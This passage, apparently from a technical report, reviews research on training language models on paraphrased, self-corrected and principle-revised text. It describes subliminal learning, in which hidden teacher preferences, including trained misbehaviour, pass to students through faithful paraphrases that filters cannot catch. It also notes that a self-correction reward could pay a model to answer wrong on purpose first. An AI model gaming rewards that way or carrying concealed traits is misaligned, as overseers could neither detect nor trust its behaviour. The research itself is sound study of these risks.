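This is weaker evidence for the filter than it looks. The reported scores differ by multiples of about 1.7 points, which implies a test of about 60 questions, so 13.3% and 19.7% are only about four questions apart. The scores at a threshold of 1.0 are also identical to those for ordinary training on the reference answers, so the version with that threshold may have lacked the second loss as well as the restatements.

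The experiment also does not show which changes of meaning get past the filter. Two sentences about the same subject often have similar lists of numbers, called embeddings, even if they disagree. In the example about the train, changing the arrival time from 16:15 to 16:35 alters a single digit, and the similarity would probably stay well above 0.8. Dropping the remark about time zones might lower the similarity more, although that is the less serious error.

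Stricter filters can make such mistakes too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate the faithfulness of paraphrases from 0 to 1, and kept only those rated above 0.95. One original sentence proposed that ecosystems would benefit from "reallocating dolphin budgets", but an accepted paraphrase recommended moving money towards dolphins. In another original, eagles rob productive species and do little work themselves, but in the accepted paraphrase the productive species do little work.

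Errors of this kind were rare. A newer model, GPT-5-mini, checked samples of the paraphrases and rejected only 1.1% to 2.1% of those the first judge had accepted. But the first judge's strictness also removed usable paraphrases. It discarded about half of the paraphrases of sentences that disparaged dolphins or eagles, and GPT-5-mini would have accepted 35% to 52% of the discarded ones.

### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

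A developer who wants several targets from one answer might paraphrase it, then paraphrase the result, and so on. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put 1,000 English sentences through 15 rounds of paraphrasing with each of eight models from the Mistral, Llama, Qwen and GPT-4o families. They also tested four of the models on Chinese sentences. In each round, a model produced ten candidates, and the most probable one became the input for the next round.

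The researchers tracked the model's certainty by the perplexity of each paraphrase given the text it paraphrased. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain of every token, and 2 means it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

To track variety, they used the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2022 as a measure of how many distinct items a set effectively contains. A program compares every pair of the n items, puts the similarities in a matrix, with 1 for identical items and 0 for items with nothing in common, and divides the matrix by n. If the eigenvalues of the result are λ₁ to λₙ, the score is

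exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

Ten identical paraphrases score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10.

Both measures fell over the rounds. The models became more confident in each paraphrase, and the candidates became more alike. However, the texts alternated between two wordings rather than settling on one. In an example from GPT-4o-mini, a sentence about the filibuster in the US Senate used "safeguard" and "dominating" in round 7, "protection" and "overpowering" in round 8, and "safeguard" and "dominating" again in round 9. By then, the livelier "steamrolling" of the human original had disappeared.

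Wang and colleagues measured this alternation with edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their score is 1 minus the average distance between paraphrases two rounds apart, so a perfect two-step cycle would score 1. Llama-3-70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. By comparison, the distance between a text and its direct paraphrase was about 0.68 in one of the experiments, which corresponds to a score of 0.32.

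A model with strong preferences would be expected to settle into a cycle of two. The instruction asks for different words with the same meaning, so if the model's favourite wording is A and its second favourite is B, it will most likely paraphrase A as B and then B as A. In support of this, each text became steadily easier for the models to reconstruct from its paraphrase. When the researchers also gave the model the previous version and told it to avoid that wording too, the text settled into a cycle of three.

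The cycles persisted when the researchers varied the prompt at random, alternated between four models, or raised the temperature as far as they could without producing nonsense. Changing 5% of the words to synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. One cause was that the procedure always kept the most probable candidate, which favours the model's preferred wording. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning, while choosing the least probable one weakened it more but caused the meaning to drift.

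These results come from repeated inference, which differs from repeated self-training because no model's weights changed between rounds. They still suggest that a chain of paraphrases is a poor way to generate varied training targets, since fifteen rounds may yield little more than two wordings. A student trained on them would learn to use those wordings. Paraphrasing the original each time avoids the loop, although a model strongly biased toward certain wordings may still produce similar versions.

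In the study's only training experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a small news classifier on a dataset enlarged by five rounds of paraphrasing. Accuracy rose from 83.1% without paraphrases to 83.8% with the most probable candidate paraphrases and 84.4% with the least probable. Variety may have helped, but the differences are small, and a news story can still be sorted by topic after changes of meaning that would make an answer wrong.

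### Preferences that survive a faithful paraphrase

Even a paraphrase that preserves the meaning exactly can change the model that trains on it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output has no apparent connection to the trait. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a student that had started as the same model chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers trained to behave badly passed on some of that behaviour in the same way.

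Gisler and colleagues tested whether paraphrases have this effect. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. In a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, they told the teacher that it loved a particular animal and should "imbue" its answers with that love. In a second instruction, they told it to paraphrase sentences faithfully and keep its own views out of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the sentences, so here too the original text was not the student's own.

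The first 1,000 sentences had nothing to do with animals. One explained how microscopes magnify small objects. GPT-4o-mini rated the paraphrases for faithfulness, and a program then removed any that contained words associated with the animal, such as "ocean", "swim" and "sonar" for dolphins. The student then trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases, ten times each, with the teacher's paraphrasing instruction but without the system prompt.

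To measure the student's preferences, the researchers asked it 50 questions, such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word", 200 times each. A control student trained on paraphrases from GPT-4.1 nano with no system prompt. The researchers then repeated the experiment for dolphins and eagles with sentences that disparaged the animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies. The table shows the percentage of the time each model named the animal.

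| Animal and type of sentence | Before training | Control student | Student of the animal-loving teacher | Difference between students (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, unrelated | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 | 19.1 |
| Dolphin, disparaging | 31.8 | 34.4 | 52.5 | 18.1 |
| Eagle, unrelated | 13.6 | 18.9 | 30.1 | 11.1 |
| Eagle, disparaging | 14.0 | 13.5 | 26.3 | 12.8 |
| Owl, unrelated | 12.9 | 13.4 | 16.9 | 3.6 |
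| Elephant, unrelated | 6.0 | 8.8 | 11.4 | 2.6 |
| Wolf, unrelated | 2.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 2.1 |

The student became fonder of dolphins even when every sentence it trained on was hostile to them. The control student read paraphrases of the same hostile sentences and its preference hardly changed, so repetition of the word "dolphin" does not explain the effect. Paraphrases that softened the hostility are also an unlikely cause, because the researchers found only seven in the dolphin teacher's checked output, or 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases in that sample.

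Only two of the five animals produced a strong effect, and the result for owls was not statistically significant. In an earlier version of the experiment, with a different paraphrasing instruction, teachers with a preference for dogs or flies passed on nothing measurable. The significance tests also account only for variation among the 50 questions, not among repeated training runs. This matters because training on paraphrases from a teacher with no special preference for eagles still raised the preference for eagles by 5.3 points. The effects for dolphins and eagles are large enough to be credible despite this, especially since both appeared twice, but those for elephants and wolves may not be.

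No human readers checked the paraphrases, and a faint difference in tone remains possible. In the unrelated sentences, the dolphin-loving teacher used "enjoy" eight times and "harmony" six times, while the teacher with no system prompt used each word once. These counts are tiny among 10,000 paraphrases, and a slightly warmer description of household objects seems unlikely to favour dolphins in particular.

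### How unrelated text can carry a preference

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a mechanism for subliminal learning. As a model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list, known as a steering vector, to the activations can shift the model's behaviour, for example towards talking about cats. The researchers measured the average change that a prompt such as "You love cats" made to a model's activations, and used that change as a steering vector.

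They tested the idea mainly on number sequences, with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. Students trained on the teacher's numbers still picked up the preference when the system prompt was removed and the vector was added to the teacher's activations, but picked up almost none of it when the prompt was kept and the vector cancelled. Training had moved the student's activations in nearly the same direction as the vector, and reversing that movement removed more than half of the trait. They repeated the tests on paraphrases, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a teacher with a preference for tigers, and a single vector again accounted for most of the effect.

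On this account, a vector that makes a model fonder of cats also alters many small choices that have nothing to do with cats. A filter deletes any mention of cats but leaves those choices in the text. The student can match them by learning a similar vector, which also makes it fonder of cats. A different model represents cats differently, so training on the same choices doesn't push it towards its own version of the vector. This would explain why the effect mostly requires the teacher and student to start as the same model.

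It would also explain why some preferences fail to transfer. The animals that Qwen2.5-7B came to prefer after training were mostly those whose steering vector had worked on the original model (a correlation of 0.75 across 16 animals). For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, neither the vector nor the training changed the model's stated preferences.

The explanation is incomplete, because the vector did not reproduce the whole effect of training in Qwen2.5-7B. The effect also depended on the training method. Blank and colleagues found it when they trained a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory, with an optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. When they updated all the weights of three models, no preference transferred. Outside researchers cannot inspect GPT-4.1 nano's activations, so it is unknown whether the same mechanism operates there.

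In 2025, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced most of the effect in number sequences to "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. They also found the effect to be fragile. According to Gisler and colleagues' account of that work, rewording the student's task prompt so that it no longer matched the teacher's was enough to reduce the transmission.

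Gisler and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the student the same paraphrasing instruction and source sentence as the teacher. Developers who paraphrase answers normally drop the instruction and pair each paraphrase with the user's original question, which changes the context much more. The effect might therefore be weaker in practice than in the experiment, at least for trivial preferences like these.

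The risk also depends on the rewriter's prompt and training. If a model paraphrases its own answers with no special instructions, it can pass on only the preferences it already has. The danger arises when the rewriter has a system prompt that the student will not see, or extra training that the student lacks. Developers sometimes want this kind of transfer, as when Kutasov and colleagues sampled answers under added instructions and removed the instructions before training. But an instruction that a developer adds for another purpose, such as giving the rewriter a cheerful persona, could affect the student in ways unrelated to the subject of the text.

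### What a reader can check

Given enough time, a reader can find a missing assumption or a changed number by comparing a paraphrase with its original. Finding a hidden preference this way may be impossible, because each paraphrase can be faithful on its own and the preference may show only in the pattern of choices across thousands of them. Filters that check meaning have the same limitation. A stricter filter would have caught the sentence that moved money towards dolphins, but it would have accepted a faithful sentence about microscopes. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced the data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

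## Training on wrong attempts followed by corrections

Some developers deliberately include mistakes in the training text to teach a model to notice and fix its own errors. They use self-correction traces, in which a wrong attempt comes before a corrected one. One example is the answer about the train, which first gives 15:35 and then corrects it to 16:15.

Based on the analysis of the loss, training on a wrong attempt followed by a correction should teach a model to write both the mistake and the correction. The model can also take a shortcut by learning to write "Wait" without learning to find errors.

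### How developers build the traces

One way to collect these examples is to have the model correct itself. The model answers a question, then receives a fixed instruction to look for errors and answer again. A program keeps only the conversations in which the first answer was wrong and the second was right. This is a version of STaR, a method that Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022 for training models on their own successful reasoning. Each correction responds to the mistake before it, but a model that rarely corrects itself produces few examples, and most of those probably involve mistakes that are easy to fix.

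Pair-SFT avoids the shortage by sampling several answers to the same question and placing a right one after a wrong one. However, the model wrote the right answer without seeing the wrong one, so the "correction" may take a different approach and never address the mistake.

A program can also insert errors into a correct solution and follow each with a signal to go back. This doesn't require any failed attempts, but somebody has to decide what counts as a plausible error.

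STaR and Pair-SFT both use an answer key to separate right answers from wrong ones, but the trained model will not have that key. Under Robert and Qader's test, using the key is safe only if the model can tell from the question and its own attempt whether the attempt is wrong.

### Training Gemini on its own corrections

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tested STaR and Pair-SFT on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The experiment is close to pure mechanical rewriting, since the model generated all the text and a program filtered and paired it.

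The researchers collected two-attempt conversations about competition mathematics problems. They ran three rounds of STaR, with new sampling and training in each, and one round of Pair-SFT. They also trained a second version of each model on data that included conversations in which both attempts were correct, to teach it not to change correct answers.

They then tested the models on 500 other problems. After each first attempt, they told the model "There might be an error in the solution above" and asked it to correct any error and rewrite the solution, without revealing whether there was one. The table shows percentages of the 500 problems, except for the change, which is in percentage points.

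| Training | First attempt correct | Second attempt correct | Change | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | −14.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR with correct-to-correct pairs | 53.6 | 54.0 | +0.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pair-SFT with correct-to-correct pairs | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

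On its second attempt, the original model corrected 23 wrong answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. The prompt was part of the cause. With Self-Refine, a prompting method in which the model criticises its answer before revising it, the same model's accuracy fell only from 52.8% to 51.8%.

Training with STaR made the model slightly more likely to change right answers to wrong ones. Every conversation in the training data began with a wrong answer, so the model was never trained to leave an answer alone. Adding examples in which both the first and second answers were correct almost stopped the model from doing this, but the model then corrected half as many wrong answers.

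Pair-SFT scored 1.8 points higher on its second attempt than on its first, a gain of nine problems. It fixed only four more wrong answers than the original model did, and nearly all of its advantage on the second attempt came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Once the training data included pairs in which both attempts were correct, the second attempt never changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one.

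### Hardly editing, and fixing only old mistakes

Kumar and colleagues measured how much the models changed their solutions on the second attempt by dividing the edit distance between the two attempts by their combined length. The original model sometimes rewrote much of its solution. The fine-tuned models made far smaller changes and often none. Training on corrections had taught them mainly to give a good first answer and then repeat it, which the researchers call behaviour collapse.

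The models also learned to correct mistakes that they no longer made, because the traces contained the original model's errors and training changed which errors the model made. As Pair-SFT went on, the model became better at correcting a stored set of the original model's attempts, even on problems outside the training data, but worse at correcting its own new attempts.

A programming experiment with Gemini 1.0 Pro had a similar result. Pair-SFT raised the share of programs the model could repair from 47.3% to 59.8% on a fixed set of faulty programs written by PaLM 2, an older Google model. But when the trained model tried to correct its own programs on HumanEval, its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3%, whereas the original model's score had risen from 53.7% to 56.7%. The fall is only three programs, but it contrasts with the large gain on PaLM 2's errors.

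### Rewarding the correction

Reinforcement learning samples new attempts from the model as it changes, so the model always practises on its current mistakes. That alone did not prevent the collapse when Kumar and colleagues rewarded correct second attempts in the ordinary way. Accuracy rose on both attempts together, and the model soon stopped changing its answers. On the training problems, a model can earn the full reward either by learning to correct itself or by getting the answer right immediately and repeating it. The reward does not favour self-correction, even though only self-correction would help with a mistake on a new problem.

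Their solution, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for correct second attempts, while a strong KL penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. Because the first attempts can't improve much, the model has to learn to change them. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and there is a bonus for improvement. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the total reward, leaving out a mild penalty for drifting from the original model, is

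r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

The researchers recommend a value of α above 1, so spoiling a right answer is costly.

After this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 60.0% on its first attempt and 64.4% on its second. It corrected 5.8% of answers and changed 1.4% from right to wrong. Without the first stage, the gain between attempts fell from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it fell to 2.6. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, Gemini 1.0 Pro went from 52.4% to 64.6%, although it had trained on a different set of problems.

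The paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points is the difference between SCoRe's gain of 4.4 points on the second attempt and the original model's loss of 11.2. Changing fewer right answers to wrong ones accounts for 14.4 of those points and correcting more wrong answers for only 1.2, although SCoRe also had fewer wrong answers to correct. Reinforcement learning on single attempts reached 61.8% on the first attempt. SCoRe scored 2.6 points higher than that, but needed a second answer to every question.

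*Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), a paper about models that answer questions about videos, points out that a reward for improvement gives a model more for fixing a mistake than for being right throughout. The bonus in SCoRe can have the same effect. Two correct attempts receive a total reward of 2, while a wrong attempt followed by a right one receives 1 + α, which is more whenever α is above 1. A model could therefore increase its reward by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. The Gemini experiment showed no sign of this, as first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

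In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that rewarding small models only for the difference between attempts often made the first attempt worse. They therefore used the reward (r₂ − r₁) + 0.5r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of tests passed on the first and second attempts. This still gives a higher reward to a repaired program than to one that was right from the start, but it gives the model some incentive to do well on the first attempt.

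Cho and colleagues also found that SCoRe's first stage failed on Qwen2.5-1.5B. When this model's second program was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Because the two programs were so similar, the penalty that keeps the first from changing also kept the second from changing, and training broke down.

The model trained with the paper's own reward scored 45.0% on its first attempt at MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, and 54.2% on its second. A version trained by SFT on a fixed set of one- and two-attempt examples went only from 44.2% to 44.4%. Another SFT method gained more than 6 points between attempts, but it started much lower and finished at 41.2%. For two other small models, the gains from SFT mostly shrank or disappeared on programming tests that the models had not trained on.

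### Self-correction in 2025 and 2026

Gemini 1.5 Flash's 11-point loss in 2024 is no longer typical. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five newer models to revise their answers without outside feedback or special training. Averaged over the models, revision improved results on every test.

The gains were largest on problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. In one test, models had to find true or false values that satisfy a logical formula. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rose from 97% to 100%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

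On harder questions with no simple way to check the answer, the models still often replaced right answers with wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. In the word game Codenames, Haiku changed its clue about 99% of the time and scored lower as a result. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with other uses of the same computing time, such as answering several times and taking the most common answer, so some of the gains may come from the extra computing time rather than from correction.

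Reasoning models now mostly correct themselves within a single long answer, where self-correction seems to do less than their writing suggests. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and used another model to find every point where a solution reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the reflections that followed an answer confirmed it, and usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

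Kang and colleagues then tested what models learn from such reflections. They cut solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and had the same model finish each one. They fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these texts, with equal numbers of tokens in each dataset, so both learned from other models' text rather than their own. On average, accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the longest versions than after training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and better correction afterwards accounted for 0.3.

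These measurements count only what happens after a solution has reached an answer. If a model doubts an intermediate step and fixes it before answering, they count it as right the first time. The results are therefore compatible with the evidence that suppressing expressions of doubt makes reasoning worse.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) sums up research on self-correction as showing that reinforcement learning, rather than SFT, makes it usable. That fits the Gemini and small-model results. But models have also learned to correct themselves from ordinary next-token training when the data and the stage of training were suitable.

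### Errors that a program can insert

The best case for inserting errors comes from Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models from scratch on school-style mathematics problems written by a program, so none of the text was a model's own output. Each problem defines quantities, such as the numbers of backpacks in different rooms of a school, in terms of one another, and the solution calculates them one by one. The arithmetic uses only whole numbers from 0 to 22 to keep it easy. The usual mistake is to start on a quantity before calculating everything it depends on.

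For some models, the program inserted true errors of this kind. Before each step, with a set probability, it named a quantity that could not yet be calculated and added a marker meaning "go back". For others, it used a cruder rule and named a quantity from a later step of the same solution. In the train example, it might start to state the arrival time, cancel that, and then convert 95 minutes into an hour and 35 minutes.

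The cruder rule can be applied without understanding the problem. Some of the errors it inserts are not really errors, because it may already be possible to calculate the later quantity. Ye and colleagues suggest that the rule works by teaching the model not to skip steps.

The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over problems of the same length as those in training and harder ones. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more errors in their data trained on fewer problems.

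| Chance of inserting an error at each step | True errors | Later steps as errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| 5% | 93.3 | 94.1 |
| 10% | 94.9 | 95.5 |
| 20% | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| 50% | 97.5 | 74.6 |

At low rates, the cruder rule worked about as well as the true errors, but at 50% it failed badly. One possible reason is that few later steps remain near the end of a solution. When only one remains, the rule makes that premature step about as likely as the right one. True errors come from a wider choice of quantities, so each is less likely.

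The same reasoning explains why the models did not simply learn to make mistakes. If a solution could continue with either of two correct steps or any of eight errors, and half of the training examples have an error at that point, each correct step has a probability of 25% and each error about 6%. A model that favours the most likely continuation will therefore write a correct step. When the rate of true errors was 20%, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. At 50%, they went back between two and four times, so they had learned to write some errors, but their accuracy was also highest at this rate.

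Leaving the errors out of the loss barely changed accuracy. At a rate of 20%, average accuracy was 96.3% with the errors left out and 96.2% with them included. A model trained on self-correction traces learns to write mistakes, as the analysis of the loss predicts, but the harm can be small if the mistakes are varied and the model usually picks its most probable continuation.

The timing of training on errors mattered more. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had trained only on error-free solutions, using true errors and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Its average accuracy was then between 85.2% and 92.9%, depending on the settings, compared with 91.8% before fine-tuning and 96.2% for a model that had seen such errors from the start. Updating all the weights raised the average to 96.9%, but it took as much data as the original training.

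The failure occurred even though mistakes were detectable. A simple classifier trained on the internal states of the model trained on error-free data could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. When the researchers used this classifier to make the model retry a step, however, accuracy on one set of the hardest problems rose only from 78% to 80%, so knowing that a step is wrong is evidently not enough to find a better one. Training from the start on errors and corrections raised accuracy to 95%.

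It is uncertain how far this applies to ordinary language models. The problems involve only one kind of mistake, every correction is right, and a special marker replaces an explanation. In a real solution, steps may depend less strictly on one another, and a later step may be a good place to begin. Ye and colleagues do not claim that their data would directly improve a commercial model. They suggest having a model rewrite real mathematics texts to include fake mistakes, which would bring the method closer to rewriting a model's own answers.

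### The habit of correcting and the ability to correct

A model that has never seen a correction may need to learn how to make one. A model that has read much of the internet may only need a reason to start. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these cases by showing a model the same mistake in two places. In one version, a user states that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the statement appears as the beginning of the model's own answer, and the model continues from there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

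1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The score compares how well a model corrects an error that appears to be its own with how well it corrects the same error made by a user. A score of 0 means that the model corrects both equally well, and a score of 1 means that it never corrects the error when it appears to be its own. Fourteen open models without special training in reasoning averaged 0.645. Their failure was partly habit, since they could correct the same errors when a user made them.

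Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 5,306 traces from a public collection of text written by reasoning models. The traces contained errors and corrections, but none were Llama's own. The blind spot shrank by 76.0% on average across three tests. On school arithmetic, it fell from 97% to 35%.

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can also fall if a model gets worse at correcting users, but Llama did get better at correcting itself. A blind spot of 97% implies that, before fine-tuning, Llama recovered from errors in its own arithmetic answers less than 3% of the time. After fine-tuning, it recovered 36% of the time. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model had probably learned a general habit of reconsidering its answers rather than new arithmetic.

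Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spot of the 14 models by 89.3% on average. The surface pattern was useful here because it triggered an ability the models already had. This may be why brief fine-tuning helped Llama but not the models in the experiments by Ye and colleagues, which had never seen a correction.

The benefit may be much smaller for models' own mistakes. The main tests used errors that Tsui had inserted or taken from other models. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may not have known enough to recognise the rest, in which case a stronger habit of saying "Wait" would not have helped.

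McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found a case in which training strengthened only the habit. They used steering vectors to push models off topic, for example towards cooking when the question was about organising closets. Llama-3.3-70B occasionally broke off and started again with a phrase such as "Wait, I made a mistake!", but smaller models rarely did.

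To teach this behaviour to Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write answers that began off topic, admitted the error and then answered properly. They left the off-topic part out of the loss and mixed these examples with normal answers, in proportions from 10% to 90%. The model restarted its answer under steering more often when the training data contained more corrections, but the share of restarts that led to a better answer stayed the same.

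Successful corrections did become more common overall, because the model tried more often. The flat success rate may also reflect the test more than the training, because the steering continued after the model restarted. When the researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B an off-topic opening without steering, about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. McKenzie and colleagues stress that they tried only one training recipe and that training under active steering might work better.

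The habit can also appear where there is nothing to correct. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct solutions by another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. They also trained it on damaged versions of the same solutions. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Training data | Average accuracy (%) |
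|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Original solutions | 66.3 |
| Sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| 67% of reasoning steps deleted | 53.5 |
| All reasoning steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

After training on shuffled steps, the model began more than 92% of its answers with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before it had written anything to reconsider. It also referred to earlier calculations that did not exist. The training loss rewards both behaviors because they match the shuffled solutions. The researchers had split the solutions at points of backtracking or checking, so many steps probably began with words like "Wait", and shuffling moved some of those steps to the front.

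Deleting two thirds of the steps had a similar effect. After this training, the model used words that signal a change of mind 45 times as often and wrote answers nine times as long, but it was less accurate than before. Removing the sentences that contained those words lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points compared with training on the original solutions. The model evidently benefited more from seeing how each step followed from the last than from the words themselves.

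## Revising answers against written principles

In critique and revision, a model also starts with a flawed answer and revises it in response to criticism. But the developer trains the student only on the prompt and the revised answer, so the original mistake is not there to copy. What the student learns depends on whether the revisions are better than the originals, and on what the revisions have in common.

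### The supervised stage of Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 to make a helpful but indiscriminate assistant less harmful. They began with a model trained on human judgments of helpfulness alone, which would often give dangerous advice when a user asked for it. The procedure was as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer, and sample its response.
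2. Draw one of 16 written principles at random. Each consists of a request for a critique and a matching request for a revision.
3. Have the model criticise its response, for example by listing the ways in which it is unethical or illegal.
4. Have the model rewrite the response in light of the critique.
5. Return to step 2 with the revised response, until there are four revisions.
6. Pair every revision with the original prompt, and train on the pairs.

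In one example, a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. In its critique, the model wrote that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal, and it then revised its answer to advise against the hacking for those reasons. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse, so the researchers added worked examples to its prompt.

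People wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model generated the other 140,335. Four revisions for each prompt gave about 731,000 targets. To preserve helpfulness, the researchers mixed in about 271,000 unedited answers to ordinary requests. They trained for one pass over this data, starting from a pretrained model rather than the helpful one that had written the text. The revisions therefore came from a model related to the student but trained further, as with DeepSeek-R1.

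The principle for each revision was chosen at random, and the student's input did not include it. By the averaging result for hidden information, the student could at best learn to imitate the mixture of revisions that all 16 principles would produce. This mixing probably caused no problems, because many of the principles were near-duplicate instructions to make the text less harmful.

Crowdworkers who compared the resulting model with others in conversation found it less harmful than the helpful model that had written the revisions, but more harmful than a model trained on human judgments of both helpfulness and harm. It was less helpful than either. Most of the method's success came from the second stage, reinforcement learning in which a model judged pairs of answers against similar principles. Bai and colleagues describe the revision stage mainly as preparation for this, since it moves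 the model's answers close enough to the desired behaviour for reinforcement learning to work efficiently.

### When another revision stops helping

Bai and colleagues scored each round of revisions with models trained to predict human preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, while helpfulness scores fell. Some loss of helpfulness is unavoidable on prompts that ask for harmful things. The researchers also warn that such scores become less reliable at the high end, where the later revisions fall. When they read the revisions, they found that the first removed most of the harmful content and later ones made only minor improvements.

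Their worked example suggests that later revisions can make an answer worse. A user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The first revision called theft unethical and illegal, and suggested food banks and assistance programmes. The second critique called this answer perfect, but the procedure required another revision, so the model reworded it slightly. The third revision added a plea not to commit a crime. The fourth critique said that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nothing in the conversation involved a child, and the final revision no longer mentioned that theft was illegal. A fixed number of rounds forces the model to make changes even when the critique finds no fault. One remedy would be to stop at that point, although that depends on critiques being reliable.

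Bai and colleagues found that many of the critiques models wrote of their own answers were inaccurate or overstated, even those from their 52-billion-parameter model. To test whether critiques were needed, they asked models to revise their answers directly. Small models' revisions scored better for harmlessness when they followed a critique, but the difference was barely noticeable for large models. The large model evidently did not need a written critique to correct an answer, and could write a good revision after a poor critique. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

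Adding principles did not raise the harmlessness scores. Bai and colleagues expected a longer list to make the answers more varied, which would help in the reinforcement learning stage, but they did not measure this.

The method reduced one kind of formulaic answer. The researchers' earlier assistant had learned to evade sensitive questions with lines like "I can't answer that", partly because raters had rewarded evasion. The revised answers rarely did this and usually explained the objection instead. After reinforcement learning, the final model was almost never evasive.

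When that second stage went on too long, the model developed a different formula, ending its answers to many harmful prompts with reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Asked whether white people are superior to other races, it rejected the idea and then assured the user of their worth. The revisions probably didn't cause this, because the fault developed while the model was being trained to score higher with a preference model. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction and accusation seemed to help, judging by samples of the answers. Training on written principles can therefore produce stock phrases that the principles don't contain, if the preference model gives those phrases high scores.

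### What a weak reviser passes on

According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the method works only when R(f(y)) > R(y), where y is the original answer, f(y) is the revision, and R scores how well an answer follows the principles. Otherwise, the survey says, the model learns to "parrot safety language". The survey reports no experiment to support this, and the condition need not hold for every revision. Because the model learns from the whole set of revisions, it can tolerate some failed ones if their faults are unrelated. But it may learn a fault that many revisions share, even if each of them is better than its original.

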